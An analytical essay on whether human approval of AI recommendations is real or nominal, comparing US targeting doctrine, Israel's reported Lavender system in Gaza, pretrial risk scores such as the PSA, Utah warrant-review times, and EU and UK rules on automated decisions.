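# Nominal human approval in AI-assisted targeting and sentencing

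## How strike targets and criminal defendants come up for human approval

Armed forces and criminal courts use software to help decide what happens to particular people. A targeting system can pick out a building or a person for attack. A risk assessment instrument can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and a program can then attach advice to the estimate. Each of these outputs is a recommendation, and nobody may carry it out until a military commander, or in court a judge, approves it.

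The dispute over such systems is mostly about how meaningful the human approval is, and it is hard to follow without knowing the two procedures. Many people work on a proposed strike before a commander decides whether to approve it, whereas a single judge decides bail based on a short report and a short hearing.

### From intelligence to a strike

The US procedure is public. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the country's senior officers lay down how commanders should choose and attack targets. Some details will have changed since. The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 with more room for AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, who draws on Bloomberg's reading of internal documents. For a planned strike, the 2018 sequence goes roughly like this:

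1. Intelligence comes in. The commander has already set objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets. Drones, satellites and intercepted signals then supply more material than analysts can read. In Task & Purpose (2026), Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls "leaving a lot of information on the floor" for want of analysts. Software now does much of this sifting, notably Maven, which every US combatant command uses, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports. There is nothing to sign yet.

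2. Someone nominates a target. An analyst opens an electronic folder on it and records what it is, what it does for the enemy and how vulnerable it is. Models that recognise faces, vehicles or voices can supply the lead, and Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marks people as suspected militants, belongs at this point. When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the target joins a list of candidates that the intelligence staff manages.

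3. Others verify it. The commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that it is what the folder makes it out to be. This is optional. The Joint Chiefs keep it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would overstretch the agencies, and an unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. Validation is compulsory: a board or similar body checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. So every target must pass a test of whether it is a permitted one as described, while a commander can skip the agencies' check on whether the description is true.

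4. Specialists estimate the civilian harm. Software pairs weapons with the target, using stored data on their effects and accuracy. Trained and certified staff then estimate the damage to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding a strike on these numbers alone, and where the expected harm passes a set level the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

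5. A lawyer reviews the plan. The staff judge advocate, the command's legal adviser, checks the choice of targets and forces. One central test is proportionality: the civilian harm that planners expect must not be excessive beside the concrete military gain. The lawyer advises and does not approve.

6. The commander decides. Planners present a draft list in order of priority, and the commander approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. The commander may also delegate the decision. This approval covers a whole list at once, and normally the commander hears a summary of the plan behind it.

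7. A unit carries out the strike. It plans the mission, confirms the identification and fires. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, the unit must cancel or suspend the attack. Staff assess the damage afterwards.

Fleeting targets go through a shorter approval process, which the Joint Chiefs call dynamic targeting. The legal tests stay the same, but the target folder may hold less detail, and approval may be much quicker when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon.

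Israel's targeting cycle has similar stages. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia, a research analyst at the defence institute, traces the cycle from sorting raw data through analysis, strike planning and legal advice to a commander's approval. Sylvia argues that the commander must understand the evidence behind a recommendation, whether an analyst or a model produced it.

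That demand is heavier than it used to be. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs treated automation mostly as databases, shared folders and weapon calculations. They encouraged its use but warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Newer tools do part of the expert's work. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software meant to supply the options a commander chooses among.

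### From arrest to a bail order

In the United States, after the police arrest someone and book them into jail, a judge decides at a first appearance whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. Release is supposed to be the norm. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), an organisation that promotes and supports pretrial risk assessment, explains in a leaflet for Fresno County, California, that any conditions must be the least restrictive that will support the defendant's return to court and law-abiding behaviour.

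Where the court uses a risk score, a pretrial officer looks up the defendant's criminal history and completes the assessment before the hearing. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, so software calculates the scores. A program such as the *PSA Scoring App* then finds the local advice for those scores and prepares a report. The judge reads the report, holds the hearing and makes the order. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three jurisdictions for *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021). They note that judges make dozens of such decisions in a single session, usually on limited information.

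### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and the commercial product COMPAS are the two best-known American instruments. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers developed the PSA from 1.5 million case records from about 300 jurisdictions, choosing the nine facts that best predicted trouble after release. The PSA combines these into three results: one score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. APPR publishes the full points system in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

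| Factor | Points: failure to appear | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | none | 2 if 22 or younger | see next row |
| Current offence is violent | none | none | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
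| Prior felony conviction | as above | 1 | as above |
| Prior violent conviction | none | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | none |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | none | none |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | none | 2 | none |

For example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. Those 4 points convert to a score of 4 out of 6. For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Those 7 points convert to a score of 5. He has 2 points on the violence scale, which is below the 4 needed to turn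 on the flag. If the police had arrested him for assault instead, the flag would be on and the other two scores would not change. If he were 23, his new-arrest score would drop to 4.

Before it adopts the PSA, each local court system has to write a Release Conditions Matrix, which turns the scores into advice. APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes the matrix as a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The same pair of scores, such as a 4 and a 5, could therefore bring light supervision in one county and stricter conditions in the next, even though the prediction is the same. Judges often depart from the advice, and when they do, they may disagree with the forecast or with the county's policy.

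The PSA covers only the time until the court disposes of the case, according to the Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). The law still presumes the defendant innocent during that time. A sentencing score, by contrast, comes after conviction and estimates the chance of a later offence. By then the judge must also weigh punishment and deterrence, so even a perfect forecast would settle less of the decision. DeMichele and colleagues repeat a warning from the researchers Skeem and Lowenkamp that error rates may be large when a court uses a score at a stage it was not designed for.

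Most of the court evidence concerns bail, not sentencing, so a finding about how judges treat a PSA report at a first appearance is at best suggestive of how they treat a risk score when they set a prison term.

### Errors and accuracy

A false positive occurs when a risk score marks as high-risk a defendant who would have returned to court and committed no new crime, or when a targeting model marks a civilian as a fighter. A false negative occurs when a defendant with a low score commits a new crime, or when the targeting model fails to identify a fighter.

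A model's raw output is a probability, and somebody must choose the threshold at which it counts as a warning. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this choice normative rather than empirical, because data cannot settle how many needless detentions one prevented crime is worth. Sylvia warns that in war, a low threshold for identifying militants could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

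False positives are also harder to detect than false negatives. DeMichele and colleagues point out that a defendant in jail cannot show that he would have met the conditions of release. A mistaken strike can similarly stay hidden unless somebody investigates whom it killed.

The plain share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a population in which fewer than 5% reoffend: a model that never predicts a new offence would be right more than 95% of the time, and useless. Researchers therefore tend to report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which does not depend on any one threshold. Pick at random one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the one who failed had the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

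$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{fail}} > S_{\text{succeed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{fail}} = S_{\text{succeed}})$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments (including the PSA and COMPAS) that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of nine sentencing instruments, found values from 0.42 (worse than a coin toss) to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was narrower, from 0.57 to 0.75.

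These instruments have some predictive power, but not a great deal. A hypothetical example shows what an AUC of about 0.7 can mean. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants would face a new arrest if the court released them all. A threshold that flags 60 of those 100 might also flag 270 of the other 900. The court would then have 330 warnings, more than four in five of them false, and would still miss 40 people. False warnings outnumber correct ones largely because the base rate is low. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research notes that most people whom courts release before trial attend their court dates and remain law-abiding. A judge who detained everyone flagged would needlessly jail 270 people along with the 60 who would have been arrested again.

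The AUC does not measure calibration, that is, whether about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

### What the rules reserve for a human

Under US joint doctrine, the commander or a delegate approves the list of strike targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In criminal cases, a judge makes the bail order, and *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a Laura and John Arnold Foundation leaflet on the California courts' website, assures readers that a judge will always make the final decision.

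The military rule is looser than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level. The directive also exempts systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover software that only draws up a list of targets. Human control over target lists therefore depends mostly on the commander's approval. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

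To describe what a human might add to such a decision, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the instrument's prediction as $f(X)$ and the judge's as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. $X$ stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. $U$ is whatever the judge can notice but the records omit, such as signs of remorse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise from sources such as the defendant's demeanour and the judge's fatigue. The same notation applies to a commander reviewing a target folder. In both settings, the effect of human approval depends on what the approver adds. Someone who uses $U$ can catch errors that the software cannot, someone who adds mostly $\varepsilon$ will tend to make the decisions worse, and someone who merely signs will leave them unchanged.

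## When an approval is nominal and when it is a decision

An approval is nominal if the person would have given it whether or not the recommendation was right. A particular case can be tested by imagining the same recommendation with different facts behind it. Suppose software marks a building as a weapons store and an officer approves the strike. Now suppose the building had been a clinic and the software had still marked it as a weapons store. If the officer would have noticed the ambulances and refused, the approval was a decision. It was nominal if nothing on the officer's screen would have looked different, or if the officer would not have looked.

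For a long run of approvals, two rates capture the same idea. One is the detection rate $d$, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The other, $f$, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects:

$$d = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad f = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{right})$$

Approvals are entirely nominal when the reviewer rejects wrong and right recommendations at the same rate ($d = f$). This is true of someone who signs everything, since both rates are zero, and of someone who refuses one case in ten at random, since those refusals have nothing to do with errors. Most reviewers probably fall somewhere between entirely nominal approval and perfect judgment. A person who would reject a third of the wrong recommendations and hardly any of the right ones is deciding something, though perhaps not enough to authorize a bombing.

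A strike recommendation is wrong if the target is not what the folder describes, or if the strike would do excessive harm to civilians. A risk score is wrong if, for example, the record behind it includes someone else's pending charge. Because the score is a probability, a low one is not wrong merely because the police later arrest the defendant again. The advice that comes with a score can also be wrong because the instrument leaves something out.

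An approval can be a decision about one kind of error and nominal for another. In some 20-second approvals in Gaza, officers reportedly checked only that the target was male. An officer who does this could reject a woman the software had marked by mistake, but would approve every civilian man it marked.

### Agreement, deference, ratification and delegation

A high agreement rate often serves as evidence of rubber-stamping, but it is weak evidence. If a share $e$ of the recommendations is wrong, the agreement rate is

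$$A = 1 - e\,d - (1 - e)\,f$$

Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer, who rejects exactly those, agrees with the software 98% of the time, but so does a reviewer who rejects 2% of cases at random, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

A judge defers to a risk score when she follows it because the instrument produced it. If she always does this, her approvals are nominal. But people often defer by default and stop deferring when something looks odd, and a judge who does that may still catch gross errors. If the software is much better at the task than the reviewer, the reviewer may do best by always following it, but the approval is still nominal, and it would be clearer to say that the software decides.

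A commander who approves a target list because a board validated it and the lawyer did not object is ratifying it. The commander might well refuse a list that had skipped legal review, so the approval is a check on procedure, but it is nominal on the question of whether a building is a clinic. An approval can also be nominal without being a ratification. A reviewer may weigh the merits for an hour and still miss an error because every document in the folder repeats it.

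When a commander delegates a decision to a subordinate, everyone knows who holds the power, and the subordinate may use it well. If the commander's approval is only nominal, the software and the people who configured it effectively determine the decision, but the paperwork still names the commander.

### What a real decision requires

Whether a reviewer would have refused a wrong recommendation is hypothetical, so outsiders usually have to infer it from the reviewer's circumstances. The five that matter most are the power to refuse, enough time, information that does not come from the recommendation, competence, and freedom from punishment for refusing.

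Two published lists address similar questions. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include a human only as a rubber stamp, and offers seven criteria for recognising them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this conclude that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

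| Condition | Wagner | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Authority to change the decision, and regular use of it | Causal power |
| Time | Time available for the task | No separate condition, but time pressure can undermine knowledge and power |
| Independent information | Access to all relevant information | Epistemic access |
| Competence | Qualification for the task | Left out on purpose |
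| No penalty for refusing | Heavy personal liability is a warning sign | Fitting intentions, which a duty to justify overrides may weaken |
| Not among the five | Support for the reviewer; a system that adapts to its operator | Self-control |

Formal authority does not by itself give a reviewer the power to refuse. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Wagner gives a doubtful case from border policing, where software scores airline passengers using booking records and social media data, and officers search the people it picks out. Officers may in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate the system and so need to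 learn about its misses as well as its hits. The evidence is thin, since it rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, but the mechanism is plausible. Some officers can help to correct the algorithm later, but this does not help the passenger they are searching.

The time a person needs to make a real decision depends on the task. Wagner cites research on partly self-driving cars in which drivers took around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver given five seconds' warning is therefore responsible for the car but has little chance of preventing a crash. But Sterz and colleagues describe someone who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and slams the stop button. They count this as a real decision, even though it took a split second.

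Neither list requires the reviewer's information to be independent of the recommendation. I think this is their main gap if the aim is to catch errors.

If the reviewer and the software rely on the same outdated database entry, full access to the database will not reveal the mistake. The reviewer needs a separate source, such as a new photograph or the defendant's account.

Seeing the recommendation first can also make a reviewer use good information badly. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high risk score acts as an anchor and makes a judge more aware of facts that fit it. Making people think about the case for a while before they decide seems to reduce the effect somewhat, although they then like the system less. Another remedy is to show the score only after the judge has formed a view.

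Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it mostly consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other conditions already cover. It is still worth listing separately because an employer can check it. Wagner gives the example of Facebook's outsourced content moderators, who are badly paid, rarely have legal training and typically get a few seconds for each item.

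Reviewers who are protected from punishment should still have to answer questions about their decisions. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain a decision may make a reviewer more attentive. But if only overrides require a written report, a reviewer with a real but vague doubt may let the recommendation stand. A fairer rule would make refusing no more burdensome for the reviewer than approving, for instance by requiring reasons for both.

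A reviewer can meet all five conditions and still be exhausted, bored or indifferent, so Sterz and colleagues include self-control and fitting intentions among their conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on their work and adds that motivating, satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely.

### Four hard cases

A fast approval can still be a decision. A radar specialist looks at a track that the software has labeled a missile, sees within five seconds that it is an airliner, and refuses approval. She approves the next track just as quickly. That approval is a decision because she would have refused if the track had looked like the airliner's. Speed counts against an approval only when the relevant errors take longer to find. Five seconds would not be enough, for example, to catch a mistake in a report that she had no time to open.

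A reviewer who always agrees with a machine that is always right may still be making decisions, depending on how the reviewer would respond to an error. Wagner thinks a human who only very rarely disagrees is "highly likely" to have too little agency. Rare disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, but it can't define nominal approval, because a perfect reviewer of a perfect machine has nothing to refuse. The reviewer's response to errors can be tested even if the machine has never made one, just as a smoke alarm can be tested in a house that has never burned.

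Reviewers may also become less careful over time. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". A reviewer may check every case at first and eventually check none, while the agreement rate stays at 100%.

A reviewer might spend forty minutes on a machine's two-page summary of why a man is probably a militant, and read nothing else. He might catch a contradiction or a weak inference. But if the software has confused two men with the same name, the summary will probably still be coherent and he will approve it. His approval is a decision about the quality of the argument, but it is only nominal as a check on the man's identity. More time would help him only if he used it to look at something other than the summary.

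A reviewer may conclude that a recommendation is wrong but sign it anyway because the last person who refused lost their post. Although she exercised real judgement, her approval is nominal because finding the error didn't change whether she signed. Her approvals would be decisions if she were willing to refuse and accept the penalty. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she still has causal power because refusal is an unattractive option rather than a pseudo-option. That bears on how much blame she deserves, but not on whether her signature protects anyone.

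### How judges review search warrants without AI

Quick approvals are older than AI. American police generally need a judge's approval before they search a home. An officer submits a sworn written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge must find probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Here the judge reviews an officer's request instead of a software recommendation.

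*Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications that went through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. The system records the time between the judge opening the file and making a decision, which is the most the judge could have spent on the review.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most (min:sec) | Median | Mean without extreme outliers |
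|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the police | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges approved 93% of warrant applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that were withdrawn. The median approval took 3 minutes 11 seconds, even without counting drunk-driving warrants, which are mostly standard forms. Review time was barely correlated with an affidavit's word count (0.069), although length did have a statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for other factors.

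The median affidavit was 979 words long. An average adult, reading 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read it. Judges may read faster, and they can reasonably skip the standard wording and the officer's credentials. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read. So a typical review may have left enough time to read the facts once and think about them briefly. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed, or did not fully read, at least half of the warrants they approved.

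Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. In principle, approvals should take longer, because a judge must check every element to approve but needs only one missing element to refuse. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open the file expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. A judge who works like this will mostly catch obvious errors.

The researchers also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random, and another 40 that judges had approved within a minute. Several had little or no basis for probable cause. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night based on nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that let the police seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector but named no owner or place, so read literally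 it covered anyone's phone of that description. The mistake was probably harmless, but it is direct evidence of a nominal approval because the judge signed a request that was defective on its face.

Not all the approvals were necessarily nominal. Judges refused some applications, and their approval rates varied widely. Some approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore reject the view that judges are a pure rubber stamp. They cannot calculate what share of bad applications judges catch, because nobody knows how many applications deserved refusal and they could not obtain the text of the denied ones. An approval rate of 98% could mean that the police rarely submit bad applications, that judges miss the bad ones, or some of both.

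The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says the data contain inaccuracies and gives its own average of about 12 minutes per warrant. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews can raise an average a great deal. The study's own mean is about 9 minutes without 17 extreme cases and almost 23 minutes with them. The claim about inaccurate data is harder to assess because the judiciary did not specify the errors in its statement.

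Even a slow and careful judge sees mainly what the police have written. De Figueiredo and colleagues recall the case of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead in her Louisville home in 2020. Later investigations found that officers had lied to obtain the warrant. A closer reading of the warrant application might have exposed the weak case for entering without knocking, but probably not the lie.

### Legal tests for token involvement

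Data protection law treats automated decisions differently from human ones, so courts and regulators have had to say when a person is involved enough for a decision to count as human. These rules do not govern warfare, and the EU has a separate directive for police and criminal courts, but the same question arises in both settings.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company can add an employee who clicks "approve". In 2017 guidance, which Wagner quotes, EU data protection authorities tried to close it by requiring human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer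 must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available input and output data. The passage does not cover time or penalties. It also does not require independent information, so a reviewer could meet the standard by studying all of the machine's data, even if that data was wrong.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, took a different approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the details as a trade secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because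 it did not make the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that the ruling applied even though people at the bank might be involved. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

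This test measures how closely outcomes follow the score, not whether the human would notice a mistake. It would therefore cover both a bank clerk who signs everything and one who checks each low score carefully and finds it justified nearly every time. That is too broad for a definition of nominal approval, but the test makes more sense as a way to ensure that somebody has to account for the score.

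The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's general ban on solely automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act uses the same wording in its rules for law enforcement.

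The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that sorts incoming patients using software's prediction of how urgent each case is. Without meaningful human involvement, the sorting is an automated decision. The ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision may also look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, a doctor who sees each patient hours later has not reviewed the order of the queue. According to a summary on the legal site Chambers, the involvement is expected to be active and genuine, and to come from someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

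An organisation can document a reviewer's authority and training without knowing whether the reviewer catches errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they mostly assume people can oversee algorithms, although the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Green would require agencies to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The most direct test would be to slip known errors into a reviewer's ordinary caseload, with safeguards against anyone acting on them, and count how many the reviewer rejects.

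## Twenty-second approvals reported from the war in Gaza

No public record shows how many wrong recommendations Israeli officers rejected in Gaza. The evidence is mostly testimony from anonymous soldiers, plus the military's own statements and some military orders that journalists have seen. In the best-known account, an intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person a computer system had marked for attack.

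Israel began bombing Gaza after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages on 7 October 2023. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the investigation in April 2024 with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six interviews, so it adds no independent confirmation.

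### How Lavender marked people

In earlier wars, the Israeli military applied the category "human target" only to senior militants, whom it might kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the incriminating evidence, find the target's address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the military extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so it did not know who they were.

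Lavender supplied the names. As Abraham's sources describe it, the system worked roughly like this:

1. The military fed it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The software picked out characteristics that these people shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
3. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
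4. The military set a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target.

Abraham takes examples of incriminating characteristics from *The Human-Machine Team*, a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book describes such a system but does not name Lavender. People familiar with Lavender later gave The Washington Post much the same list for its December 2024 investigation, and added that appearing in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

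Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to B., that was the peak, and the number "changed all the time" with the threshold. On days when officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. Not everyone marked was necessarily attacked. B. speaks of killing "thousands", but nobody has published a count.

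About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that the software had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The military then let officers adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. Officers told Abraham that they were expected, in effect, to treat Lavender's output as an order.

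The 90% figure depends heavily on who counts as affiliated and less on chance, because a sample of that size can measure an error rate to within a few percentage points. One source wondered whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it some time ago, counted. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have accepted some civilians as correctly marked. The figure also applies only to the threshold in force at the time, which officers sometimes lowered. Even at face value, it meant that about one marked person in ten was a mistake, and the military knew this when it gave permission.

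### What the officer checked in 20 seconds

B. said that officers at first checked the machine's output for errors, but later checked only that the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake. The check seems to have involved listening to an intercepted call, since B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one.

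B. told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage" and did dozens a day. He felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". In a less often quoted part, he said that once he had confirmed the target was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

The 20 seconds therefore covered the confirmation that a marked person was a valid target. In the American sequence, this corresponds to the checks between nominating a target and estimating civilian harm. Abraham's sources describe several further steps before a bomb fell:

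1. Officers entered the man into tracking software, such as a program called Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when he seemed to have entered his family's home.
2. They chose a weapon. For junior militants it was normally an unguided bomb that could bring down the whole house, because the military wanted to save its more expensive ones.
3. They compared an estimate of the number of civilians in the house with the number the rules allowed them to kill.
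4. Someone approved the strike. The military says this is always an operational commander. Abraham's sources do not give a time for this step, though one said they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.
5. The air force bombed the house, sometimes hours after the alert. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. and had moved his family elsewhere before the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building.

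As described, none of these steps rechecked whether the man was a militant. The estimate of civilian harm counted the people around him and assumed that he was one. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and that this happened often. Listening for a male voice would not have caught these mistakes, because the new user was also male.

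The quotation has changed in retelling. Abraham's introduction describes the 20 seconds as the time before "authorizing a bombing" and omits the later examination that B. mentioned. In a follow-up the same month, +972 Magazine attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural. By September, London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* had described commanders signing off bombings in as little as 20 seconds, which applies the figure to a different person and a different decision. The Guardian attributes the remark that the machine "did it coldly" to one officer and the 20 seconds to "another" Lavender user, while Abraham attributes both remarks to B.

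### How many civilians a strike could endanger

The examination of collateral damage was only as strict as the limit it applied. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, gives the fullest account of those limits. Reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped vet, approve or strike targets. They also reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers familiar with them.

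| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected civilian deaths; sometimes up to 5; rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October 2023, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day; the military dropped this cap two days later |
| 5 November 2023 | More than 10 requires special permission if the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
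| Late January 2024 | More than 10 requires special permission for nearly everyone except the most senior Hamas commanders |

Abraham's sources had described similar limits. One said the limit was 20 civilians for each junior militant, and another said it was 15. B. recalled a limit of 15 in the first week, which fell to five and later rose again. By comparison, a US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said he needed permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

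A limit of 20 can mean that an officer may decide alone up to that number but must still judge whether each target is worth the harm, or it can mean that anything under 20 is acceptable. Abraham's sources say the military applied the numbers in the second way, to all suspected junior militants and without weighing each case. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that no fixed number for a category of targets can guarantee that each strike is proportionate. The Times's account of the order establishes how much authority officers had, but not how much thought they gave to each use of it.

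Officers also needed to know how many people were in a building. In the most careful version, they hacked a target's phone to hear who was near him, or traced the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. But 17 soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely relied on a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone and Wi-Fi activity to estimate what share of each sector's residents had stayed. It then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

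$$\text{people in the building} = \text{pre-war residents} \times \text{share of the sector's residents still there}$$

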